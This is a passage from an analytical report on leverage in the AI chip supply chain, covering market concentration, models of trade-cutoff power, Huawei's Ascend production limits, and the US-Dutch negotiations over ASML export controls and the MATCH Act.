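Akimitsu gives only the leading firm's share for accelerators and leading-edge fabrication. The implied figures square that share and allow for different ways of dividing the rest. The published indices are lower bounds because they leave out the squared shares of small firms that the underlying sources group together. This hardly matters for packaging, where the index would rise only to 8,200 if a single rival held the 10 per cent that TSMC does not. The shares are less certain than the arithmetic, since most come from market-research firms and can change from quarter to quarter.

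A high index does not necessarily mean that a supplier can do much harm by raising its price. Akimitsu points out that a more expensive input raises the cost of the final product only in proportion to its share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise would raise the chip's cost by less than 1 per cent, whereas losing the gallium could stop production. China, which produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, restricted supply by requiring export licences from 2023 and banning exports to the United States in 2024.

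The index also doesn't measure how long it would take to replace a supplier. Gallium scores 9,804, almost as high as EUV machines, but other countries could replace Chinese gallium much sooner than they could build a second ASML. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. According to an assessment that Akimitsu cites, existing alumina and zinc processing could supply five times current gallium production. A state that relies on a chokepoint in a negotiation therefore needs a separate estimate of how quickly the other side could get around it.

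### Many companies, one government

The HHI usually measures concentration by company, but a buyer state may worry more about governments. Suppose a state that bought all its accelerators from Nvidia now buys a third each from Nvidia, AMD and Google. Its index by company falls from 10,000 to 3,333, which helps if Nvidia raises prices or runs short. But its index by government stays at 10,000, because all three companies are American and the FDPR covers their advanced chips, so a single US government decision could stop all three deliveries.

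The same gap appears elsewhere in Akimitsu's data. The index for developers of frontier AI models is about 500 by organisation and more than 5,500 by country, because American and Chinese organisations produce nearly all the models. Cloud computing scores 1,410 by company, below the American threshold. The three largest providers are all American and together hold 63 per cent of the market, so an index by home country must be at least 3,969.

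Counting by country can mislead too, because several governments may be able to block the same sale. South Korea can restrict exports of memory made by SK Hynix, and so can the United States, through its Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR). Market shares don't show this because they assign each sale to one supplier. A second government with a veto makes a buyer less safe, since both governments have to agree to the sale, whereas a second supplier makes the buyer safer because either company can fill the order.

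Huawei's Ascend chips are the main accelerators whose delivery Washington cannot forbid, although American guidance on the legal risks of using them discourages some buyers. A state that bought 90 per cent of its accelerators from American companies and 10 per cent from Huawei would have an HHI by government of 8,200, which still suggests near-total dependence. In the formal models, however, buying that 10 per cent from Huawei greatly reduces the harm from an American cut-off, provided that Huawei can expand supply. The HHI is therefore a poor guide to bargaining power when it is near the top of its range.

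### Power through selective cuts

A cut-off also harms industries that never bought the missing product directly. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, model how this harm spreads. In the short run, firms in the model cannot find new suppliers, prices do not move, and a supplier that runs short cuts all its deliveries in the same proportion. A 5 per cent shortage of integrated circuits then removes 5 per cent of all the final goods that depend on them, a loss of about $250 billion out of about $5 trillion. In the long run, the economy adjusts and the loss falls to about 5 per cent of what buyers spend on the circuits, or $25 billion in a $500 billion market.

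Elliott and Jackson define country A's power over country B as the highest value that A can achieve for this ratio:

percentage of B's GDP lost ÷ percentage of A's GDP lost.

Country A can choose which exports or imports to cut. In one example, A has 70 units of labour and B has 50. A makes a component that both countries use, and it cuts deliveries to B by a tenth while keeping its own factories fully supplied. One unit of labour becomes idle in A and five in B, where more of the later production takes place. B loses 10 per cent of its GDP and A loses about 1.4 per cent, so A's power over B is 7. B can retaliate only by buying less of the component, which would cause the same losses, so B's power over A is one-seventh.

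A country does well on this measure if few of its own workers depend on the sales it cuts and much of the target's economy depends on the missing product. Two countries can also have great power over each other through different products. Lithography machines seem to give the country that sells them this kind of power, since their value is small compared with that of the electronics that depend on them. But production in the model falls as soon as deliveries do, while a scanner already in a fab keeps working. Refusing to sell new machines therefore mainly limits a chipmaker's expansion, though refusing spare parts and servicing can reduce its existing output.

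This kind of power tends to shrink with time. Once prices can change, scarce components go to the buyers who value them most, and the loss falls to somewhere between the short-run and long-run figures. The loss may not fall at all if the component has only one final use and every producer needs it. Elliott and Jackson also find that a target that redirects its own purchases and sales can send some of the damage back to the country that started the disruption. They cite studies of natural disasters in which firms could hardly replace missing inputs within a quarter but could do so to some extent within a year. A threat to cut supplies may therefore be strongest when it is sudden, and weaker against a government that has had time to build up stocks.

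The paper's worked examples are small invented economies. They show how to calculate power without establishing how much the Netherlands or South Korea has.

### Power through a complete break in trade

*Economic Power in International Trade* uses a 2022 OECD table of trade between eighty economies, each divided into fifty industries, to simulate a two-way trade ban between each of the 3,160 possible pairs of economies. In each simulation, a tenth of the banned trade continues through evasion and firms find other partners for 70 per cent of the rest, so 27 per cent of the original trade disappears. Factories cannot easily substitute other inputs for a missing one, and the shortages spread to their customers.

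The calculation then compares the percentage of economic activity that each side loses. If the weaker side loses x and the stronger side loses y, the asymmetry between them is

(x − y) ÷ (x + y).

The result is 0 if both lose equally and close to 1 if nearly all the harm falls on one side. In a break between Taiwan and China, Taiwan would lose 7.43 per cent of its activity and China 0.63 per cent. The asymmetry is their difference (6.80) divided by their sum (8.06), or 0.84. The table covers this and other relationships that matter for the AI supply chain.

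| Relationship | Loss to the secondary state | Loss to the larger power | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan and China | 7.43% | 0.63% | 0.84 |
| South Korea and China | 5.55% | 0.86% | 0.73 |
| South Korea and the United States | 3.26% | 0.20% | 0.89 |
| Japan and China | 2.57% | 0.89% | 0.49 |
| Japan and the United States | 1.91% | 0.24% | 0.77 |
| Malaysia and China | 5.75% | 0.27% | 0.91 |
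| UAE and China | 4.29% | 0.38% | 0.84 |
| Saudi Arabia and China | 2.27% | 0.44% | 0.67 |

Japan and South Korea would each lose more from a break with China than from one with the United States. But they could do even less harm in return to the United States than to China, so they are in a weaker position with the United States.

Economic size explains most of these results, because the same loss in dollars is a smaller share of a larger economy. The larger economy is the stronger side in 94 per cent of pairs. What a country sells can occasionally outweigh size. South Korea's economy is a third larger than Australia's, but South Korea would lose more in a break between them (about 1.2 per cent of its activity, compared with about 0.8 per cent for Australia) because its factories need Australian fuel and ores.

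The model is much less suited to measuring chokepoints. The Netherlands has a trade-weighted average score of −0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, which puts it on the weaker side against its main partners. But the model's fifty industries are too few to separate lithography from other machinery, and it treats all the products of one industry as interchangeable, as if a Chinese fab that lost access to ASML's scanners could use other machinery of the same value. The score therefore describes Dutch trade as a whole and doesn't capture the product that gives the Dutch government most of its leverage over chips. The model probably understates the importance of Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory for the same reason.

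Time to adjust has a different effect here than in Elliott and Jackson's model. If firms replace more of the lost trade, both sides' losses fall by nearly the same proportion, so the asymmetry hardly changes. Across a range of assumptions, the same side remains stronger in at least 99 per cent of pairs. Allowing prices to change usually helps the stronger side more, so the gap widens more often than it narrows. Preparation may therefore make a break in trade easier for a secondary state to survive without improving its position relative to its opponent.

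### A comparison with past sanctions

If the measure is sound, countries should mostly impose sanctions on partners weaker than themselves. *Economic Power in International Trade* tests this against 45 decisions to restrict trade between 1998 and 2022. The country or coalition that opened the dispute was the stronger side in 32 of 36 cases. Only three of the nine retaliations came from the stronger side, as one would expect of countries responding to a more powerful opponent. In a separate database, the side imposing sanctions was stronger in 170 of 185 episodes, and in 94 of 109 when episodes involving the United States or China are excluded.

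This is a good fit, but the test is not very demanding. The larger economy is nearly always the stronger one in the model, so a simple rule that large countries sanction small ones would probably fit almost as well. The test also covers only who imposed sanctions, not whether they worked. Both records omit threats that succeeded before any sanctions were imposed, which may be the most effective uses of economic power.

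Two of the exceptions are India's restrictions on trade with China in 2020 and Pakistan's restrictions on trade with India in 2019. Each country was much the weaker side, but it acted after a political or territorial shock and evidently cared about something other than relative losses. A government may also have the means to do great harm and good reasons never to use them. An estimate of the damage from a cut-off therefore cannot show whether a government would order one or give in to one.

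### How many chips Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's output differ largely because analysts count different things. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. A die is a single piece of processed silicon. Each 910C contains two, so counting dies gives a figure twice as high as counting finished chips.

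In 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A third of the 2026 capacity would be enough for millions of Ascend dies, and all of it for tens of millions a year. But SMIC has other customers. TrendForce warned in *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) that competition for the same lines could limit Cambricon, another Chinese maker of accelerators, and Tom's Hardware noted that smartphone processors also take up capacity on them.

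A die also needs memory to work as an accelerator. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* relayed SemiAnalysis's calculation that Huawei had access to enough dies for 805,000 910C chips a year but lacked the HBM to complete them all. Some of those dies came from a stockpile that TSMC had made. Chinese firms had accumulated about 11.4 million stacks of HBM from Samsung. At eight stacks per chip, that would be enough for roughly 1.4 million 910Cs, if Huawei got all of it.

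The research group Epoch AI therefore treats memory as the limit on Huawei's production. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, using Chinese HBM, stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM, and slower kinds of memory. With only Chinese-made HBM, the figure could stay at around 1 per cent through 2028. Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows towards 2030, and a different bottleneck to replace it.

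The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also put Huawei's output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026. It assumed that Huawei would make two million chips that year and four million in 2027, which it considered very aggressive. Even so, the figure would fall to 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's output would grow faster. At the same ratio of chips to computing power, the 600,000 chips in Bloomberg's report would give Huawei a little over 1 per cent in 2026. The agreement with Epoch is partly a coincidence, because Epoch tried to estimate what Huawei will actually produce, while the Council showed how little Huawei would achieve even with an implausibly large number of chips.

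More recent reports suggest that the shortage continues. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that at its September 2026 conference, Huawei brought the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in November no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own brand without saying who made it.

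Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* that in early December Huawei asked prospective customers for the Ascend 960DT to supply their own HBM. For a foreign buyer, that would defeat much of the purpose of turning to Huawei, since the FDPR covers HBM from the established suppliers. Huawei's researchers have designed a memory stack with a connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the current standard, but buyers cannot tell from a design when to expect deliveries.

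### How the Ascend 950 compares with Nvidia's chips

A post on the industry forum SemiWiki relays analysts' estimate that the Ascend 950 has about 6 per cent of the processing capability of Nvidia's VR200 "superchip". A superchip is a module with two accelerators and a general-purpose processor, so if the estimate refers to the whole module, one Ascend 950 would have about 12 per cent of the capability of one Nvidia accelerator. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (Stan, 2026) gives a consistent assessment. It puts the 2,008 chips Huawei recently offered Egypt at roughly the capability of a few hundred top Nvidia processors, or somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of an Nvidia processor per chip. Up to 600 of the chips might be an older model, which would lower the average.

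Memory speed also matters, because an accelerator sits idle while it waits for data. In its roadmap, Huawei promised that the 950PR, the first version of the chip, would have in-house memory moving up to 1.6 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. That is about half the published figure for Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022.

Huawei tries to compensate by connecting very large numbers of chips. The system it presented in September 2026 is meant to make a million processors work together. But a buyer that needs eight chips to do the work of one also needs more networking equipment, cooling and space. Each calculation also tends to use more electricity, because SMIC's manufacturing process is less advanced than TSMC's. A Gulf state with cheap power might accept this more readily than a country whose grid is already short of capacity.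 The size of these disadvantages depends on the AI model and on how well the chips communicate, so a buyer cannot calculate it from peak speeds alone.

Software is a further obstacle, since most AI developers have written their programs for Nvidia's chips. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). For now, customers use Huawei's processors mostly for inference, which means running existing models, as SemiWiki's post also notes. Training a large model is harder because thousands of chips must exchange results continually, and a fault in one can hold up the rest. A state that mainly wants to run existing models in its own language could manage with Ascend chips much sooner than one that wants to train frontier models.

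### What is left for export

China could use everything that Huawei makes. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the country's shortage of AI chips to worsen as demand grows. Analysts expect Chinese accelerators to supply 90 per cent of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware (*China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, has said that Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Success at home strengthens Huawei but leaves fewer chips for foreign buyers. Any chips exported in the next year or two will probably be ones that Chinese customers would have bought.

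The record so far is consistent with this. According to Stan, in 2025 Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand processors, all of them its second-best model because it was making too few 910Cs. None of those offers led to a completed deal. The sale to Egypt would be the first confirmed export of Ascend chips.

Huawei is a realistic alternative for a government that wants a modest national data centre, but not for a Gulf state that wants hundreds of thousands of accelerators. SemiWiki's post gives a production goal of about 100,000 for the 950DT, the more powerful version of the chip. An order for 2,000 would take 2 per cent of that, and Huawei could probably fill it if it wanted to, but an order for 100,000 would take all of it. Several governments can also threaten to buy from Huawei at the same time, although it could not supply them all. An American negotiator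 who knows this has reason to take the first threat more seriously than later ones.

Production figures cannot show whether Huawei would supply a foreign government before a Chinese company. Huawei has some reason to do so because, as Stan observes, a completed sale would demonstrate that foreign demand exists and that Huawei can meet it. The Chinese government might also value the diplomatic benefit. But a small shipment made for these reasons would not guarantee a larger one, and a buyer would need to know whether a larger one would follow before planning around Chinese chips.

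### Chinese chipmaking tools

A seller state, by contrast, worries about how soon China could do without its machines. For EUV machines, which only ASML makes, that is still not soon. For the older DUV machines, the evidence is mostly indirect. If Chinese toolmakers could already supply enough equally good machines, Chinese fabs would have little need for ASML's, and Washington would gain little by trying to stop the sales.

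Huawei has launched a chip toolmaking company called SiCarrier and is expanding its own factories, which could soon rival SMIC's in capacity, according to The Decoder. Even after a Chinese prototype scanner prints a good test pattern, replacing ASML's scanners would take time. The machine would have to align dozens of layers to within a few nanometres, day and night, and its manufacturer would have to build many of them and train engineers to keep them running.

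Forecasts of Chinese chip output therefore depend partly on the policies of seller states. SMIC's projected growth from 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027 requires more equipment, much of it of types made mainly by Dutch, Japanese and American firms. SemiAnalysis also noted that export controls do not cover all of Huawei's own fabs, so some can still buy foreign tools. If the Netherlands and Japan stopped supplying and servicing such equipment, Huawei would probably make fewer chips than these forecasts suggest, and buyer states would have a weaker alternative to Nvidia.

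## Interviews: what officials said about the Dutch export talks of 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, American officials persuaded the Netherlands to restrict sales of ASML's immersion DUV machines to China. ASML's market position suggests that the Dutch could have asked for a great deal in return, since the company has a monopoly on EUV machines and only one competitor in immersion DUV, Nikon of Japan. But Dutch leverage also depended on what American officials thought they would lose by ignoring Dutch objections, which market shares don't show.

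*Challenges to Chokepoints*, a blog post of May 2026, draws on interviews with senior former American and Dutch officials involved in the talks and concludes that ASML by itself gave the Netherlands little leverage. The text of the post does not give the number of interviewees. Dylan, who signed the post with only his first name, called it a preview of a forthcoming paper, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. He described himself as a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard who had led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute. Dylan Rogers is the only person in the Kennedy Trust's *Introducing our Kennedy Scholars for 2025-26* who fits that description.

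### The sequence of controls

The Dutch government had already yielded to American pressure once, over EUV. It approved an export licence for China in 2018 (van der Lugt, 2024, *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*), and American defence officials raised the matter with their Dutch counterparts that winter. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020) reports that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government and that White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with the prime minister, Mark Rutte. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, a senior American official was blunter, reminding Dutch diplomats that ASML needed American components and that Washington could stop their export to the Netherlands. The Dutch government did not renew the licence in 2019, before ASML had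 shipped any EUV machines to China. The first commercial electronics made with EUV went on sale that year (VerWey, 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*).

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American advanced chipmaking equipment to China, then asked its allies to adopt similar controls. Dutch ministers objected publicly. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that Washington could not simply impose such changes, "because the Americans need us too", and the economics minister, Micky Adriaansens, wanted something substantial in return. President Biden raised the subject with Prime Minister Rutte at the White House in January 2023, and later that month Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, concluded a deal with the Dutch that neither government published. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export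 Controls Deal* noted that The Hague could also tighten its policy without announcing it, for example by switching from case-by-case review of licence applications to a presumption of denial. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how closely the later Dutch rules followed the agreement.

In March 2023 the Dutch government said it would control the "most advanced" immersion machines, without defining them. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls*, ASML assumed this meant the NXT:2000i and later models, and the regulation that the government published on 30 June confirmed it. The licence requirement took effect on 1 September. The minister cited national security and called the measure "country-neutral" in the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM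 affected as well* relayed a Reuters report that Washington was not satisfied with the measure.

The United States acted on its dissatisfaction in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) cut the de minimis threshold to zero for a group of older immersion machines bound for advanced fabs. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government had since partly revoked a licence for two of the company's newest immersion models. In April, American officials were reportedly urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers already owned (Lim, 2024, *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*).

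In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for the older machines, which ended American jurisdiction over them under the zero threshold. ASML called this a technical change in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), since it would now apply to The Hague for licences instead of Washington. In December 2024 the United States issued new versions of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which, according to Rogers, control the reexport of ASML's machines from third countries. The Dutch government revised its own list again in January 2025, with effect from April.

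### The overlay thresholds

The Dutch rules use two measurements to decide which DUV machines need a licence. The regulation of June 2023, in the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), applies only to machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less. The standard formula for this resolution, with the constant that the regulation specifies, is

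0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. An immersion scanner with 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35 has a resolution of about 36 nanometres, so it meets the test. A machine without the film of water, with an aperture of 0.93, has a resolution of about 52 nanometres and needs no licence.

The other measurement, *overlay*, separates newer immersion scanners from older ones. It is the error with which a machine places one pattern on top of another. The regulation uses the "dedicated chuck overlay", which applies when the same machine prints both patterns. Keeping this error small matters most to a fab without EUV, because in multi-patterning, lines from one exposure have to fit between lines from another. If neighbouring lines from different exposures should be 20 nanometres apart, an error of 1.5 nanometres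 changes the gap by 7.5 per cent, and one of 2.4 nanometres by 12 per cent.

| Maximum overlay error | ASML machines | Licence requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i, NXT:2100i | Dutch, from 1 September 2023 |
| Above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm | NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i | American, for advanced fabs only, from 17 November 2023; Dutch, from 7 September 2024 |

In 2023 the Dutch government set its export control threshold at 1.50 nanometres, which left ASML free to sell machines that van der Lugt calls the company's cash cows. ASML said at the time that it expected no material effect on its finances. The American rule set the threshold at 2.40 nanometres for advanced fabs, and the Dutch rule of 2024 used the same figure (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*, 2024). The Netherlands regained the right to decide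 on each application, but only by adopting the American definition of sensitive machines. Dutch officials expected the change to bring nine applications at first and five a year after that.

### Signs of Dutch leverage

Rogers's interviewees agreed that, without American pressure, the Dutch would not have restricted immersion machines when they did. One former US official told him that the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to". The Dutch therefore had something to bargain over, and Rogers lists several signs that they bargained successfully.

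The United States restricted its own toolmakers before it had a Dutch commitment, and Lam Research suffered most. The measures addressed a Dutch complaint that Chinese fabs were using American deposition and etching tools to make up for their lack of EUV machines. Alan Estevez, the senior Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, said in October 2022 that allies kept asking whether the United States had "skin in the game", and he described the controls as a down payment. A former official called them a bet that the Dutch would agree quickly.

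This concession was probably less complete than Rogers suggests. Van der Lugt says that the first American measures left out etching tools until Dutch companies complained. The rule of October 2023 partly supports her, because it added advanced etching equipment to the American control list. BIS had removed an earlier entry for such tools in 2015. American firms still could not sell etching tools to every Chinese customer before the 2023 rule, because the 2022 measures restricted exports for use in making advanced chips. The 2023 addition may have been a second concession to the Dutch, although BIS justified it solely on national security grounds.

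The Dutch also waited seven months after the deal to start requiring licences, and in September 2023 the government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping the restricted machines until January 2024. Reports suggest that 21 DUV machines went to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023, and its share of immersion DUV sales rose from 26 to 45 per cent.

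The Dutch government won less than those percentages suggest. They include machines that no government had yet restricted, and Chinese chipmakers who expected tighter rules had good reason to buy early. China's share of immersion sales reached 70 per cent in 2024, after the Dutch had revoked the licences for the newest models, so much of the demand must have been for older machines. The extra months were still valuable to the Dutch, because they could hold out for better terms while shipments continued.

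Rogers suggests that even the zero threshold could be a sign of Dutch leverage, because it came months after the deal and let the Dutch tell Beijing that Washington had forced them. He quotes no official saying this was its purpose. Van der Lugt sees the same rule as Washington overruling the Dutch only four months after they had set their own limits. Her reading better fits the reports of American dissatisfaction in June, though a rule imposed against Dutch wishes could still have given the Dutch a useful excuse in Beijing.

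When Rogers asked where Dutch influence had come from, officials from both countries mentioned control of ASML. They also mentioned a small team of Dutch officials who could argue technical details with the Americans, the personal attention of Rutte and his national security adviser, and close cooperation between the government and ASML, whose representatives sometimes joined the same calls.

### The American threat in reserve

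Rogers nevertheless concludes that the Dutch did not use ASML to change American decisions. In his view, Washington would not have imposed the October 2022 controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking, so it did not impose them simply to win Dutch support. He also reports that the two governments had fully agreed the timetable for the January 2023 deal in advance, so the delay the Dutch seemed to have won was planned.

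The agreed timetable is weaker evidence than Rogers suggests. The Dutch may have obtained a slow schedule as part of the bargain, so the delay may still be a sign of leverage. The timetable also doesn't explain the shipments of late 2023, which alarmed the Americans. One former US official said that somebody had "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced" a commitment. The volume of sales surprised the Dutch government too. According to an American official, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, responded to the criticism by blaming the Dutch government, and Rutte later reprimanded him. The shipments may therefore show that ASML used its licences skilfully, with little help from Dutch diplomacy.

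Rogers counts the revocation of the licences as a sign of American power because it came soon after Washington learned of the shipments. But ASML said in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the licence covered shipments in 2023, that the revocation affected a small number of customers, and that it expected no material effect on its 2023 results. ASML had already made most of the sales by the time the Dutch gave way.

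Rogers's most important evidence concerns the US decision not to use the FDPR to claim jurisdiction over ASML's machines from the beginning. One former official called the rule a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to use. Several thought they should have pushed harder or moved faster. The officials gave two main reasons for holding back. Some had worried that allied companies would "design out" American components, which would weaken American controls in the long run. More often, they said the Biden administration wanted its allies to cooperate willingly. No former US official cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

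This is good evidence that nobody in Washington expected the Dutch to withhold ASML's machines, but the Dutch may still have had some leverage. Rogers defines leverage as a state's ability to change a leading power's decisions through the risk that the state will use its chokepoint as a weapon. That definition excludes Washington's wish to keep the Dutch as a willing ally, which bargaining theory would count as a source of leverage. Washington would have lost something it valued by forcing the issue, and the Dutch could use that to obtain better terms.

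One worry was that ASML would design out its American parts. This would be slow and expensive, but it would give the Dutch an alternative, because ASML would have less to fear from an American cut-off. Many of the companies that commented on the October 2022 controls told BIS that the measures encouraged foreign firms to avoid American products. BIS answered that it had refined the rules partly to reduce this incentive.

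### ASML's American technology

Replacing those parts would be difficult, because much of ASML's EUV technology came from the United States. After Congress cut funding for EUV research at the Department of Energy in 1996, Intel organised a consortium to continue it. ASML founded a European consortium with the German optics company Zeiss, and the two groups merged in 1999. Tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. ASML obtained a licence to the American research, and two years later it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company. No other lithography company then had access to the American patents.

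ASML still depends on its American operations. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the EUV light source in San Diego, and another subsidiary develops inspection tools in San Jose. The former Silicon Valley Group site in Connecticut is its largest research centre outside Europe. The machines also contain chips that American companies designed with American software. Most of these examples concern EUV, whereas the talks were about DUV, but the chips alone bring both kinds of machine under the FDPR.

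Rogers explains the result using the political economist Susan Strange's concept of *structural power*, the ability to set the framework within which other states and companies deal with each other. He argues that American dominance of chip design connects nearly every step of the supply chain to the United States in some way, so Washington can always escalate further than an ally can. One interviewee found Dutch retaliation "hard to imagine" and doubted that the Netherlands could win such an exchange.

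### Three conditions for leverage

From this case, Rogers derives three conditions that a secondary state must meet to have meaningful leverage:

- It controls a chokepoint that the leading powers cannot easily replace.
- Losing access to the chokepoint would cost the leading power more than it would cost the secondary state.
- The secondary state can withstand retaliation, in the same field or in others, for as long as it needs to.

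The Netherlands has a chokepoint that nobody can soon replace, at least in EUV, but it is much less able to withstand retaliation. Van der Lugt reports that American negotiators brought US support for Ukraine into the talks, which would have been a powerful threat to a European government less than two years after Russia's full-scale invasion.

The comparison of costs is harder to apply, since Rogers does not say how to measure them. Lost ASML sales would be a much larger share of the Dutch economy than of the American one, but American chip and cloud companies could lose more in dollars. The condition is also stricter than the participation constraint, under which the threat of even a modest loss can win a small concession. The Dutch might therefore win a few more months of sales, a relatively small concession for Washington, and still be unable to prevent the controls, which is close to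 what happened.

Timing may be a separate condition for leverage. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that this kind of leverage could lose value over time, because a state may be able to use it, or threaten to, only once before others diversify. Few customers could leave ASML quickly, but a Dutch embargo would give the United States a strong reason to fund a domestic competitor.

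### ASML as a European bargaining asset

Van der Lugt agrees that the United States coerced the Netherlands, but she argues that Europe failed to use ASML, which she calls the European Union's most important bargaining chip. Export control is a national responsibility, so the Dutch negotiated largely alone. The largest member states were preoccupied with the effect of American subsidies on their car industries and hoped to trade ASML's cooperation for relief. She thinks they should have traded it for the chip technology that Europe lacks.

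She thought the American rule of October 2023 turned the matter into a trade dispute, because the Dutch had already settled the security question in June. Trade is an EU responsibility, and the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument lets it respond when another country uses economic pressure to change European policies. She hoped member states would consider using it. She added that ASML needs the income from its older machines to pay for the research that maintains its technological lead, so the American restrictions could eventually weaken that lead.

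If van der Lugt is right, the Dutch mainly lacked protection from retaliation, which a larger economy could provide. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* questions whether the EU can act as one on export controls. It also notes that nearly all of ASML's sales are in Asia and the United States, so an embargo would cut off its main customers. The interviews cannot settle this disagreement because they concern what the Netherlands achieved mostly by itself. Rutte did consult the German and French governments in early 2023, but nobody tested how Washington would respond to a joint European refusal. Even a united EU would have to deal with the American components inside ASML's machines.

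### How much the interviews can establish

Rogers chose ASML as a "most likely" case, reasoning that if the strongest chokepoint gives a government little leverage, weaker ones should give even less. That works only if ASML is the strongest case in every way that matters, and it is not. ASML is very hard to replace, but it is unusually dependent on American technology, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence. A company with more competitors and fewer American ties might give its government more leverage. The talks also concerned immersion DUV machines, for which ASML has a competitor, so they did not directly test the leverage its EUV monopoly provides.

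Rogers studies a single case, so he cannot show which of his three conditions was decisive or whether all of them are necessary. To show this, he would need to compare the Netherlands with a state that met the conditions and got its way.

Rogers does not report how many people he interviewed, which matters most for his finding that no former American official mentioned retaliation. If a third of the relevant officials had worried about it and would have said so, there would still have been a 13 per cent chance that none of five randomly chosen officials mentioned it. With ten officials, the chance would have been about 2 per cent. Rogers also counted the reasons that came up in the interviews, and an official who did not mention retaliation may not have ruled it out.

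Hindsight may also have shaped what the officials said. Those who wished they had acted sooner knew by then how many machines ASML had shipped, and people who once held power may prefer to remember their restraint as a choice. Some evidence from the time supports them. In January 2023, nine months before the zero threshold, CEPA reported that Washington had threatened to block sales to China of equipment containing even a trace of American technology, so the option was already available. But that threat, like the warning about components in 2019, is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's statement that the administration worked with allies "rather than coerce them". The Dutch prime minister Dick Schoof said in January 2025 that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). The restraint that former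 officials remember seems to have applied more to the use of one legal instrument than to US pressure as a whole.

Biden's officials showed that restraint mainly because they valued willing allies. The Dutch gained time partly for this reason, and it would have helped them even if ASML had been a less important company. A US administration that cared less about alliances would have had little reason to wait, apart from the risk that ASML would redesign its machines to avoid American parts. Members of Congress have since proposed the MATCH Act, which would press the same allies by law. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes the bill as aimed mainly at ASML and its Japanese competitors.

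## Case record: the Dutch and Japanese response to the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would require the Commerce Department to extend American controls to Dutch or Japanese machines if the Netherlands or Japan failed to match American limits on chipmaking tools for China by a fixed date. The Biden administration had kept this step in reserve as a threat. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington state, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026. The Dutch government has publicly opposed it since May, but the measure appeared in the final text of the annual US defence bill on 8 December.

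### What the bill would require

The original text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (US Congress, 2026) covers tools that China does not yet make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Officials would draw up the list, but it would have to include several kinds of etching and deposition equipment and all immersion DUV machines, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The bill therefore drops the overlay distinction on which Dutch policy depends. Dutch officials review applications to export immersion machines case by case, whereas the bill would apply a policy of denial to all such machines.

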